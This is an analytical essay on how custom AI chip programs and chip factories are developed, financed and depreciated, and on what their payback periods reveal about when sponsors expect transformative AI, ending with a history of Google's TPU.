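# Custom AI chip programs and chip factory plans as evidence of when their sponsors expect transformative AI

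## How custom AI chips are made and paid for

Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI design their own AI chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has committed to large quantities of chips that other companies design, and SpaceX and Tesla plan a factory to make their own chips. Such programs run for years, and a common estimate is that they pay back over three to ten years. Yet some of the people who lead these companies say publicly that they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, within a few years. Some also predict transformative AI, which would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Someone who believed this would seem to have little reason to spend money on hardware that pays back only after such AI arrives. Perhaps these leaders privately expect slower progress than they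 describe, or perhaps the spending makes sense on a short timetable too. Telling which requires knowing how a chip program works, what it costs and when it pays back.

### The chip and the companies behind it

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does many thousands of the individual multiplications at once. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs. AI companies use accelerators both for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. A custom chip is an accelerator that a company designs or commissions for its own use.

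Companies want custom AI chips mainly because they spend so much on computing. The research group Epoch AI found that the release price of Nvidia's flagship AI chip rose from $5,700 in 2016 to $34,000 in 2022, although each generation also did more work per dollar. In January 2026, the group estimated that chips and the computing time to run them made up 54 to 62 percent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which it had a breakdown. The price of a GPU includes Nvidia's profit and the cost of flexibility that a company with one dominant kind of work may not need. Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, told analysts in September 2026 that OpenAI's first custom chip runs frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). Broadcom sells that chip, and the figure applies to a design fitted to one customer's models.

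Large users also want a supply that no single seller controls. TrendForce's *The 2026 Semiconductor Inflection Point* links the growth of in-house chips at Amazon, Google, Meta and Alibaba to demand for inference and a wish to regain control over computing. Morningstar's investor note *Broadcom* forecasts that custom chips will reach a quarter of all AI computing.

At least five parties take part in a custom chip program. The sponsor pays for the chip, decides what it must do, and writes the software that turns AI models into instructions for it. A design partner converts the sponsor's plan into a layout that a factory can produce, supplies ready-made circuits such as the fast links between chips, and usually manages the order with the factory. Broadcom is the leading design partner and calls its custom chips XPUs. CRN reported that XPUs brought in 73 percent of Broadcom's $16.7 billion of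 AI revenue in the three months to early August 2026. A sponsor can change partners or add one. Morningstar expected Google to add a second supplier, rumored to be MediaTek of Taiwan, and Broadcom to keep most of the volume.

The processor comes from a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs in factories called fabs. For leading-edge accelerators, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Memory makers supply the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor. A data center operator, often the sponsor, provides the building, electricity and cooling.

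Any of these parties can delay the others. Broadcom does not supply memory, but Tan warned that the memory shortage can keep customers from putting Broadcom's chips to work on time, as can late construction of data center shells. A shipped chip earns nothing until there is a building to run it in. Tan expected to ship $350 billion of AI semiconductors to the company's large customers in two years, but would not promise that customers would have all 30 gigawatts running by then. A gigawatt is a billion watts of electrical power, and the industry uses it to measure how much AI hardware is in place. Funding can also come from outside the sponsor. Broadcom has brought in the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to help finance deployments by OpenAI and Anthropic.

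### From architecture to deployment

Engineers first design the architecture, choosing how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit next to them and how fast chips will exchange data. They simulate how each choice would perform on the models they expect to run. This stage takes perhaps three to six months. The sponsor takes its largest technical risk here, because the chip will mostly run models that nobody has trained yet.

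Designers then describe the circuits in a specialized programming language. Verification engineers, who often outnumber the designers, run simulations to catch errors while they are still cheap to fix. Another team places billions of transistors and routes the wires between them. These tasks overlap and together commonly take nine to fifteen months.

Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry. Changes after tape-out are slow and expensive because the foundry prints circuits using light and patterned plates called masks, and a changed design needs new masks. A leading-edge wafer, the disc of silicon that carries many copies of the chip, then spends three or four months in the factory.

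The first working samples are called test silicon. Engineers run real models on them and look for faults. A serious fault forces a second tape-out, which adds another four to six months or more. If the samples pass, the sponsor qualifies the design for volume production, which takes six to nine months to reach useful quantities. At this stage the foundry or a contractor also joins the processor to its memory in a single package. Packaging has its own bottlenecks. TrendForce describes TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS, as a strategic focal point for the performance of the whole system. Racks of chips go into a data center only after these steps.

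A custom AI chip usually starts doing useful work two to three years after the decision to build it, though the time varies widely. OpenAI, for example, puts the design cycle of its first chip at nine months.

Estimates of design costs differ by a factor of ten or more. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* is the usual source for the high end. ("2nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement of any part of the chip.) The article gives two reasons to expect a lower cost. Large companies can reuse working circuits and code they already own, and the estimate assumes traditional methods, without the AI-assisted design software that shortens the job. But it also says that such companies spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on a whole platform, which may yield several chips. The semiconductor analysts at SemiAnalysis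 think the widely circulated figures are far too high. They had worked with startups that produced chips on TSMC's older, cheaper 7nm process for $50 million to $75 million, including software, design and tape-out. A startup's first chip is also a smaller undertaking than one meant to carry much of Google's or Meta's work. Several hundred million dollars is a reasonable figure for a large sponsor's leading-edge chip today, but it is a judgment based on two weak sources.

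### The break-even rule

The sponsor spends the development money once per design, however many chips it later orders. Each chip it deploys then saves something compared with buying a GPU. So:

chips needed to break even = development cost ÷ saving per chip

A hypothetical program that costs $600 million to develop and saves $6,000 per chip breaks even at 100,000 chips. If the sponsor deploys 50,000 chips a quarter after two to three years of design, it recovers the development cost in two quarters of deployment.

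The saving should be calculated for equal amounts of work. Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, and a custom chip costs $18,000 but does only 80 percent as much. The custom chip replaces $24,000 worth of GPU capacity, so it saves $6,000, not the $12,000 difference in price. The saving also depends heavily on Nvidia's prices. If Nvidia cut the GPU's price by a tenth, to $27,000, the replaced capacity would be worth $21,600 and the saving would fall to $3,600. Break-even would rise from 100,000 chips to about 167,000. The sponsor might not mind, since it probably also buys GPUs and would pay less for them, perhaps because Nvidia knew it had an alternative.

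Interest raises the break-even point only modestly. If the $600 million is spent on average a year and a half before the first deployment, and the cost of capital is 10 percent a year, the sum to recover becomes about $692 million and the break-even point about 115,000 chips. With a development cost of $60 million, in the range that SemiAnalysis reports, 10,000 chips would be enough to break even, or less than three weeks of deployment. Repeated development is a greater burden on a sponsor, because a company that brings out a new chip every year has to recover a new development cost every year and keep paying its software team in between.

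These design costs are small compared with the cost of the hardware. Ten designs at the high estimate of $724 million each would cost about 2 percent of the $350 billion of AI semiconductors that Tan expects to ship in two years. The rest of a sponsor's spending goes on chips, memory, buildings and power, and a company that bought GPUs instead would have to pay for most of that anyway. Designing a chip is therefore a separate decision from buying a great deal of computing, and it involves far less money.

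### Four periods

People who speak of a chip program's "payback" may have any of four periods in mind.

Design lead time runs from the decision to begin until the first chips do useful work, typically two to three years. Recovery of the development cost then begins and lasts until the savings have covered it, which takes a matter of quarters for a sponsor with large volumes. Service life is the number of years a chip or machine stays worth running, counted from when each machine is installed. The payback period of a fab is the time until the factory's earnings have covered the cost of building it. Tom's Hardware has reported an estimate of $28 billion for a 2nm fab. If such a fab took three years to build and then earned a hypothetical $4 billion a year, its owner would recover the cost ten years after breaking ground. A sponsor that orders from a foundry doesn't directly bear that cost or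 wait, because TSMC pays for the fab and spreads the cost over many customers.

A chip's service life and a fab's payback period are often between three and ten years. Design lead time can be up to three years. Recovering the development cost takes three years or more only if volumes are lower than expected. At 8,000 chips a quarter, the program in the example above would need just over three years from the start of deployment.

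Larger figures often come from adding periods together. Suppose the invented program starts in January 2027, deploys its first chips in July 2029, and recovers its development cost by the end of 2029, three years after the start. It keeps deploying chips until the end of 2030, and each chip runs for six years, so the last ones retire at the end of 2036. This could accurately be called a three-year program or a ten-year program, but the ten-year figure runs until the last chips retire, seven years after the program recovered its development cost.

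### Service lives in the accounts

Companies publish numbers for only one of the four periods, service life. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years the company expects to use it, and they call each year's share depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a company that pays $40,000 for a chip and expects to use it for four years, so it reports an expense of $10,000 each year. Raising the expected life to eight years halves the yearly expense and increases profits, even though the chip hasn't changed.

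Four of the sponsors state these lives in their published accounts. The table uses the 2025 *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* from both Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Amazon, the annual report of Microsoft (2026) for the year to June 2026, and the results that Meta (2025) issued when it last changed its estimate.

| Company | Life of servers and network equipment | Latest change |
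|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Generally six years | Raised to six years by 2023 |
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut from six to five for some equipment, January 2025 |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Raised to 5.5 years, January 2025 |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised from four to six years, July 2022 |

Until 2025, the companies were lengthening the useful lives they assumed for their servers. Alphabet's extension lowered its depreciation by $3.9 billion in 2023, TechRadar reported. For Microsoft, *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*, by the financial data firm Hudson Labs, finds no change in server lives since 2022. Then, in the same month of 2025, Amazon shortened its server lives and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly AI, and the change added $1.4 billion to its 2025 depreciation. Meta's change lowered its 2025 depreciation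 by $2.92 billion, according to figures Hudson Labs drew from Meta's annual report. More recently, the Israeli business news site CTech reported that Meta had extended the lives of some servers that do not run AI to seven years.

None of the four policies lists custom chips separately. Google and Amazon group their own accelerators with ordinary web servers and purchased GPUs, and Amazon has not identified which equipment it gave a shorter useful life. So outsiders cannot tell from the accounts how long a sponsor expects its own chip to last.

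Buildings last much longer. Alphabet depreciates data centers and offices over seven to 40 years, and Amazon uses up to 40. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) announced that it was extending the assumed useful life of its data centers and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history and how it expects to use them. Most of the money, however, goes on short-lived assets. These made up roughly two thirds of Microsoft's $41 billion of capital spending in the preceding quarter and were mainly GPUs and ordinary processors.

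### Are the lives too long?

The investor Michael Burry started the current argument in late 2025 by accusing the large cloud companies of understating depreciation. He estimated that they would understate it by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to the National Law Review, Burry thinks the economic life of AI hardware matches a replacement cycle of two to three years, whereas the companies depreciate it over four to six. Nvidia answered that its customers choose four to six years based on how long they have seen the chips stay in use.

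The operating record favors Nvidia on how long chips keep running. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) lists when cloud companies withdrew old Nvidia models: the K80 at about seven years, the V100 at eight on Microsoft's cloud and the P100 at nine on Google's. These ages count from a model's launch, so a machine bought two years later served two years less. Breakdowns did not cause these withdrawals. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced 0.36 percent of their A100 chips a year and 0.82 percent of the newer H100s. Zeoli points out that the often-cited 9 percent failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 counts interruptions to the job, most of which a restart could fix.

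A chip can become unprofitable while it still works. Fortune (2026) reports that Brightman, an investment analyst, treats an asset as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers depreciation, running costs and the cost of capital. By that test, Brightman finds that AI hardware becomes obsolete well before five or six years. Zeoli partly agrees, arguing that the hardware lasts but earns most of its money early, and that no large cloud company's depreciation schedule follows that pattern.

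A hypothetical $30,000 chip shows how both sides can be right. After power and upkeep, it earns $13,000, $9,500 and $7,500 in its first three years, then $3,000, $1,000 and $500 as newer chips push down the price of its work. Ignoring interest, it earns back its cost in three years. Its owner still has reason to run it for six, because even in the last year it brings in more than it costs to operate. A six-year life in the accounts therefore correctly describes how long the chip is used. But depreciation is $5,000 every year, so after three years the books still value the chip at $15,000, though it will earn only $4,500 more. In the fourth year it fails Brightman's test. American accounting rules require a write-down when expected cash falls below book value, but as Rajgopal notes, companies usually apply this rule to groups of assets, so earnings from new chips can hide the shortfall on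 old ones.

Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, makes the best case for the companies. In accounting, a machine's useful life is the period over which a particular company expects to use it, so two companies can honestly choose different lives for the same machine. A company that sells its servers after three years should also subtract the expected resale price from the cost it depreciates, which narrows the gap in yearly depreciation between a short life and a long one. If managers choose too long a life, the company later records higher charges or losses on early retirement. Amazon took about $920 million of such charges on equipment it retired early, around the time it shortened its useful-life estimate. Cooper accepts that depreciation in the early years may be too low, but blames American rules that let a company depreciate an asset as a whole when its parts wear out at different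 speeds.

theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, expects Nvidia's faster release cycle to pull the usual six years down to about five. That seems nearer the mark than Burry's two or three, at least for how long companies will keep chips running. It leaves open how soon the chips earn back their price, which Rajgopal rightly treats as a separate question. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. That may well be true, and yet an old chip can be productive without having been a good investment.

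There is even less evidence for custom chips. Outsiders can check the value of an old GPU against what people pay to rent or buy it. Google and Amazon rent out their own accelerators, which gives some indication of their price, but Meta doesn't rent computing to outsiders. Such specialized equipment can be valuable to its owner but worth very little to anyone else, so a sponsor that stopped needing its chips early could not count on selling them.

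## When a payback period reveals an expected date for transformative AI

The argument from a chip program to its sponsor's expectations runs as follows:

1. A company invests only if it expects to get its money back.
2. Getting the money back takes N years.
3. So the company expects transformative AI to be at least about N years away.

The conclusion also assumes that the investment stops paying off once transformative AI arrives. If a company believes this and is sure of the date, the argument works. Its investments then have an implied horizon, the shortest time until transformative AI at which they would still make sense. An observer can compare that with the company's stated horizon, the time until AGI or a similar milestone that its leaders give in public. If the implied horizon is ten years and the stated one is three, something is wrong with either the statement or the investment.

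### Reading expectations from spending

In *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport infers OpenAI's expectations from its products. In 2021 Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, predicted that software would soon do more and more of the work people do. Four years later OpenAI was turning to generated video and advertising, which Newport takes as a sign that the company expects less than it did. But advertising also pays for chips, and a company that thinks it needs enormous amounts of computing has good reason to raise money wherever it can.

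The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that depreciation schedules "encode the bet." Tunguz calculates that the large cloud companies would need $180 billion of AI revenue a year to repay $431 billion of spending over five years, when they had $35 billion. Tunguz also mentions that Alphabet has sold a bond that matures in 2126. The bond doesn't show that Alphabet expects a century without transformative AI, because the lenders carry much of the risk, and Alphabet would benefit from having borrowed at today's rate if transformative AI pushed up interest rates.

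Other writers take heavy spending as a sign of short horizons. The investor David Cahn, in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, imagines a "market-implied AGI probability" that rises with total spending on data centers. In 2025, Cahn thought that only AGI could justify the investments then proposed, and was surprised that spending kept growing while prominent researchers moved their expected dates later. Since then, Anthropic has become profitable, in the second quarter of 2026, according to SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. Ordinary revenue now explains more of the spending than it did. Expected dates have also moved earlier again. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold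 for AI dramatically speeding up AI progress.

Wachter and Wachter (2026) make the most careful inference from companies' spending to their managers' beliefs, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from 2024 through 2027, using forecasts for the last two years, and get about $2.45 trillion. They estimate that the five companies started with $620 billion of equipment, and assume that a machine lasts four years and that the last dollar invested just pays for itself. To justify the spending, managers must then believe that AI has already made the sector about 2.7 times as productive as before. For individual companies, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. These figures measure how large a change managers believe in, not when they expect the next one. Wachter and Wachter also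 name ways they could be wrong. In a bubble, managers would be mistaken about productivity. In a race expected to have one outright winner, each company would build as if it were that winner. Cautious managers, by contrast, would invest less than their beliefs warrant.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why the company wasn't buying more computing if AGI was imminent. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei answered that he was less sure when the revenue would come than when the technology would. Patel's question assumes that computing will be worth more once AGI exists, whereas the payback argument assumes it will be worth less. Anyone trying to infer an expected date for AGI from a chip program has to settle which assumption is right first.

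### A small model

A formula makes the dependence exact. A company spends I today on hardware that earns c a year for L years. The discount rate r reflects that money later is worth less than money now. Transformative AI has the same chance h of arriving in each year, so the probability that it has not arrived by year t is e^(−ht). Once it arrives, it multiplies the yearly earnings by k. If k is 0 the hardware becomes worthless to its owner, if k is 1 nothing changes, and if k is 2 the hardware earns twice as much. The value of the investment is then:

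value = −I + ∫₀ᴸ c·e^(−rt)·[e^(−ht) + k(1 − e^(−ht))] dt

The bracket is the average of the two possible states of the world in year t, weighted by their probabilities. The integral has a simple solution. Let A(s) stand for (1 − e^(−sL))/s. Then:

present value of earnings = c·[k·A(r) + (1 − k)·A(r + h)]

Suppose an investment of 100 earns 25 a year for ten years, and the discount rate is 10 percent. Its payback period is four years, or just over five with discounting. If the company thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving within three years, h is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 3, or 0.231. A(0.10) is 6.32 and A(0.331) is 2.91. With k = 0, the earnings are worth 25 × 2.91, or about 73, which is less than the 100 invested, so the company should not invest. With k = 1, they are worth 25 × 6.32, or about 158, so it should invest.

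The table gives the present value of the earnings for two median arrival times. The last column gives the implied horizon, the shortest median arrival time at which the company still recovers its 100.

| k | Median arrival in 3 years | Median arrival in 10 years | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 120 | 5.6 years |
| 0.2 | 90 | 128 | 4.0 years |
| 0.5 | 115 | 139 | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 158 | 158 | None |
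| 2 | 243 | 196 | None |

In the top row, the payback argument works about as its supporters expect. A company that makes this investment and believes its hardware will become worthless must think that transformative AI is probably more than five years off. At k = 1, the expected date does not affect the calculation, so the investment is not evidence of when the company expects transformative AI. At k = 2, the inference is reversed, because a company that expects transformative AI in three years values the hardware more than one that expects it in ten.

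The argument fails well before k reaches 1. If the company's median forecast for transformative AI is three years away, the investment breaks even at k = 0.32, so the company could hold that forecast and still buy a ten-year machine if the hardware kept a third of its earning power. Above k = 0.63, the company would invest even if it expected transformative AI tomorrow.

A faster payback also weakens the inference. If the hardware earned 35 a year, it would return its cost in just under three years, and the company could justify buying it even with k = 0 and a median of three years. A sponsor with large volumes recovers the cost of designing a chip within a few quarters of deployment, so the design cost alone can reveal very little. But a factory starts earning only years after the money is spent. If the same 100 had to be spent three years before the first earnings, the investment would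 be worth only about 73 at k = 0, even with a median of ten years. If k is low, a decision to build a factory therefore reveals more than a decision to design a chip.

A median of three years is within the range of current opinion. Cotra's naive extrapolation, which assumes that the recent acceleration of AI research compounds, puts superintelligence within a year.

### What a chip would earn afterwards

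The case for a high k starts with AI research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls compute (computing power) "perhaps the most important resource" for that research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Researchers, human or artificial, need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. The formula agrees with a guess by METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, that AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive to double the overall speed of research, since 3.5^0.55 is almost exactly 2.

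The formula also gives a rough value for k. If AI multiplies the supply of research labor by ten while the number of chips stays the same, an extra chip adds about 3.5 times as much progress as before, because far more ideas are waiting to be tested. If the number of chips also grows tenfold, an extra chip adds only as much progress as it did at the start. So k is above 1 for research only while AI labor grows faster than the stock of chips. This estimate may be too low, since AI researchers also run on chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, counts both research and running AI workers across the economy as uses of chips, and estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives about 1.9 times the research speed, whereas the number of AI workers grows roughly in proportion to the chips.

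Wachter and Wachter's model follows the same course. When AI becomes 2.7 times as productive, the output of existing equipment immediately rises by 93 percent, which corresponds to a k of about 1.9. Companies then build more, and in the simplest version of the model the return on a unit of equipment returns to its original level a year later. Real companies would take longer, because chips, power and buildings take time to secure. The prospect of a boom is enough to justify buying early. In the model, a 50 percent chance of another boom in the following year raises the stock of equipment that companies want from about $1.7 trillion to $3.0 trillion.

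Current prices support the same conclusion. Dylan Patel puts the cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year and says that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, two to four times today's price, to get 70 percent of the world's new compute in 2028. Patel calls that amount of compute a very aggressive goal, and the price is an estimate of what reaching it would take, not a forecast. The estimate also assumes that AI still can't replace a whole white-collar worker. If it could, each unit of work might sell for less, since, as Patel says, a million new software engineers would lower the price of software engineering.

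On the same podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argued that the shortage must attract new supply because a chip factory would lead to far more revenue than it costs. He estimated that $6 billion of spending on a factory adds enough capacity to produce a gigawatt of AI hardware every year. With each gigawatt bringing in about $100 billion a year, the factory would lead to more than $1 trillion of AI revenue over five years. Dylan Patel agreed that new supply would come, but not within the next three years, because the makers of the most specialized equipment react late and the whole supply chain would have to expand together. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years can therefore reasonably expect chips to be scarce when it arrives, whereas ten years would leave time to build the factories.

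An old chip may not earn its owner much, even when compute is expensive. Dylan Patel says that the chips now being deployed do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. In *When Will AI Be Both Powerful and Profitable?*, the investment firm Research Affiliates describes a data center limited to 50 megawatts of power. If a new generation of chips does twice the work per watt, the operator has a reason to replace the old ones even if they still run. The firm calculates that if chips earn most of their return in their first three years, the $650 billion of investment announced for 2026 adds only about $215 billion of lasting capital.

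Whether an old chip stays in use when the price of compute rises depends on whether electricity or new chips are scarce. Suppose the chip earns 25 a year, and transformative AI triples the price of its work, raising its earnings to 75. A new chip that draws the same power and does four times as much work earns 300. If new chips are for sale at 100 each and there is no spare electricity, the owner scraps the old chip, and its k is 0 despite the higher price of compute. If the factories are sold out, the owner keeps the old chip running, and k is 3. A custom chip is also designed for particular kinds of model, so a general-purpose GPU might adapt better if AI researchers, or AI systems doing research, found a very different kind. Cahn doubts for similar reasons that a stockpile of compute would hold its value.

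The owner might also not be allowed to keep the earnings. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that auditors verify how AI companies use their chips and that companies spend no more than 15 percent of their compute on making models more capable. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. In their illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Such a rule would lower k by pushing chips into less valuable work, though the chips would still earn money. It would also push back the date of transformative AI, which would help the sponsor if k is below 1. Dylan Patel thinks AI companies already earn less per megawatt than they could because they hold back their best models for safety reasons.

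Expropriation would be worse for the owner. Parrack describes a nine-to-one lead over China in AI compute as the United States' main advantage, and a government that agreed might want to control the hardware directly. Although the chips would be extremely valuable, k could be near 0 for the company that bought them, depending on what compensation it received.

Money might also matter less if AI made nearly everything cheap, and a company might then not care what its chips earned. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models the contrary case, in which households get the use of AI labor in proportion to their wealth and so have a strong reason to hold wealth when transformative AI arrives. In this model, interest rates settle at about 35 percent afterward if the economy then grows by 30 percent a year. High rates make long-lived hardware a worse investment.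 At a discount rate of 35 percent from the start, the earnings in the example above would be worth only 69 with k = 1, and the company would not invest. That case is extreme, because rates would reach that level only after transformative AI arrives, but it means that r and h are not really independent.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also combines interest rates with asset prices. If investors expected AGI soon, interest rates would be high, assets that AGI needs would be expensive, and companies that AGI could replace or whose profits lie far in the future would be cheap. AI chips are among the assets AGI needs, but a chip program that takes years to produce anything has distant profits.

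For chips already in place when transformative AI arrives, a k somewhat above 1 seems the most likely value in the first year or two, falling afterwards as new chips displace them. Only seizure, a very strict cap, or replacement so quick that factories had somehow kept up would bring the average k below 0.3 over the remaining life of the hardware. A sponsor might give these events a combined probability of a fifth or a third. Even then, k averaged across all outcomes would be well above the level at which the payback argument starts to work. The argument would be more convincing for a specialized chip in a data center short of power than for the power supply or the building.

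### Other reasons to invest

Even if k is 0, a sponsor may invest for reasons that have little to do with when it expects transformative AI.

A leader who speaks of AGI in three years may mean that this is the most likely date, that AGI has an even chance of arriving by then, or only that it could. The forecasts that Wachter and Wachter collect span a very wide range of dates. In March 2026, the median date for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2028, with the middle half of the distribution running from late 2026 to 2031. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047.

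Whether an investment is worth making can depend on the shape of the distribution of arrival dates as well as its median. In the model above, a median of three years made hardware with k = 0 worth 73. Now suppose a company gives a 50 percent chance that transformative AI arrives in exactly three years and a 50 percent chance that it does not arrive within the hardware's ten-year life. The median is still three years, but the company collects earnings worth 65 in the first case and 158 in the second. The investment is worth about 111 on average, so the company should make it. A company can therefore sincerely hold a three-year median and still invest because transformative AI might arrive later.

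A company rarely pays for a chip program all at once. It designs a chip, tests samples and only then orders in volume. Suppose the design costs 10, and two years later the company can pay another 90 for hardware that earns 25 a year for ten years. The company thinks transformative AI may have made the hardware worthless by then, in which case it will order nothing. If transformative AI still looks remote, the hardware's discounted earnings will be worth 158 at that point, a gain of 68 after paying the 90. Discounted back over the two years, that gain is worth about 56 today, so an 18 percent chance of it is enough to justify spending 10 on the design. The company could therefore be more than 80 percent confident of transformative AI within two years and still start the program. The implied horizon should be calculated from what the sponsor has committed to pay, minus what it could recover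 by cancelling, rather than from the announced total.

**Competition.** Sequoia Capital's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that if you knew AI would be as important as the internet and you owned the only AI company in the world, you would take your time building, wait for revenue and improve the design of your data centers as you learned. Companies are therefore hurrying because they have rivals. A company may build because it fears what a competitor will do with a lead, whether it expects transformative AI in three years or in fifteen. Wachter and Wachter make the same point using the economic result that contestants in a winner-take-all contest together invest more than the prize justifies.

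A custom chip program can pay for itself even if the company uses few of the chips, because it can help the company bargain with Nvidia. If a company buys $30 billion of GPUs a year and Nvidia cuts the price by 5 percent because the company has its own design, the company saves $1.5 billion in the first year. A large sponsor's design probably costs several hundred million dollars, so the payback period would be less than a year from the discount. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because neither side publishes the prices, and they would see only a chip program with disappointing volumes.

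The person who predicts AGI in interviews is usually the chief executive, but the decision to start a chip program may come from engineers who want a better machine, a finance department that wants lower costs, or a board that thinks the chief executive is too optimistic. A program can therefore show what a committee was willing to approve without showing what any member believed. When one person controls both the spending and the public statements, as in a company with a dominant founder, a mismatch between them is harder to attribute to disagreement within the company. That person may still have reasons to exaggerate in public, because a short timeline attracts investors and staff.

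A leader may use "AGI" in a narrower sense, expecting AI that matches people at most intellectual work by 2028 but thinking the economy will take another decade to reorganize around it. Hospitals, courts and factories have to change how they work, and many of their customers would rather they didn't. Those years would be excellent for a chip's owner, because the models would be good enough to sell to everyone and most of the buyers would still be arriving. Amodei takes a version of this view when he distinguishes the date the technology arrives from the date the revenue does. A sponsor who holds it can comfortably invest over five or ten years.

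### How far the evidence should move an observer

These explanations do not make chip programs worthless as evidence. They limit how much an observer can learn, and a likelihood ratio is a convenient way to say how much. Here the ratio is the probability that a company would start the program if it privately expected transformative AI to be far off, divided by the probability that it would do so if it expected it soon:

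new odds of a long horizon = old odds × P(program, given a long horizon) ÷ P(program, given a short horizon)

Suppose an observer thinks a sponsor's leaders are equally likely to expect transformative AI within five years or later. The observer estimates that 80 percent of companies of this size would start a custom chip program if they expected it later, and 60 percent would if they expected it within five years. The ratio is 80 ÷ 60, or 1.33, so learning that the sponsor has a program raises the probability that its leaders expect a later date from 50 to 57 percent. If the observer decides that chips will become more valuable after transformative AI arrives, and raises the 60 percent estimate to 90, the ratio falls below 1 and the probability drops to 47 percent. Either estimate is reasonable, so the existence of a program is weak evidence of when its sponsor expects transformative AI.

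An investment is much stronger evidence of a long horizon if companies with short horizons would almost never make it. If 30 percent of companies with long horizons would sign an unbreakable contract for a factory that earns nothing for several years, and only 5 percent of those with short horizons would, the ratio is 6, and signing raises the probability that a company has a long horizon from 50 to 86 percent. The ratio is high when the wait for the first earnings is long, the commitment is large and binding, and the hardware would be of little use afterwards.

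Counting programs doesn't add much either. If five sponsors had decided independently, their ratios of 1.33 each would combine to about 4.2, enough to raise the observer's probability that the industry as a whole privately expects a slow transition from 50 to 81 percent. But the sponsors buy from the same chip company, watch one another closely and hire one another's engineers. If all five started programs because GPUs were expensive, the second program gave the observer almost no new evidence.

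## Google's TPU program

Google has made its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for longer than any other sponsor. It started the program because of a forecast about speech recognition, at a time when its leaders gave no dates for AGI.

### A forecast about voice search

Google's engineers discussed putting special chips in their data centers as early as 2006, but decided against it because the few programs that could use them could run almost for free on spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) attributes the change of plan to a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognized their speech would force Google to double its data centers. Meeting that demand with ordinary processors would have been very expensive. Google therefore began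 an urgent project to build an inference chip, aiming for ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training.

The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months, compared with the two to three years typical today. It saved time by keeping the design simple. The TPU came on a card that fitted into a disk slot in Google's existing servers, and the server sent it instructions one at a time. The designers also left out circuits for skipping multiplications by zero because they would have taken too long to add. Google began using the first TPUs in 2015.

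Most of the chip's speed came from a grid of 65,536 small units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data passes from one unit to the next, so the chip reads its memory less often. This saves energy because reading memory takes much more energy than arithmetic. The units work with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying them can take a sixth of the energy of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers.

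Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU against an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six neural networks that represented 95 percent of Google's demand for inference. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast and did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt. The GPU was only slightly faster than the Intel chip because it works best on large batches of requests, and users couldn't wait for those to be collected. The testers were Google engineers, and Nvidia was selling better GPUs by the time they published. But the K80 was the GPU that Google's data centers had in 2015, so it was a fair comparison for judging Google's decision. Because the TPU was designed in a hurry, it had slower memory than the K80. With the K80's memory, it would have been about three times as fast as it was.

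The six networks included RankBrain, which helped rank search results, and part of Google's translation system. Another came from AlphaGo, the Go-playing program by Google's AI lab DeepMind, and was of a type that made up only 5 percent of TPU use in July 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told a conference that the company had worked on TPUs since "a long time before AI was fashionable."

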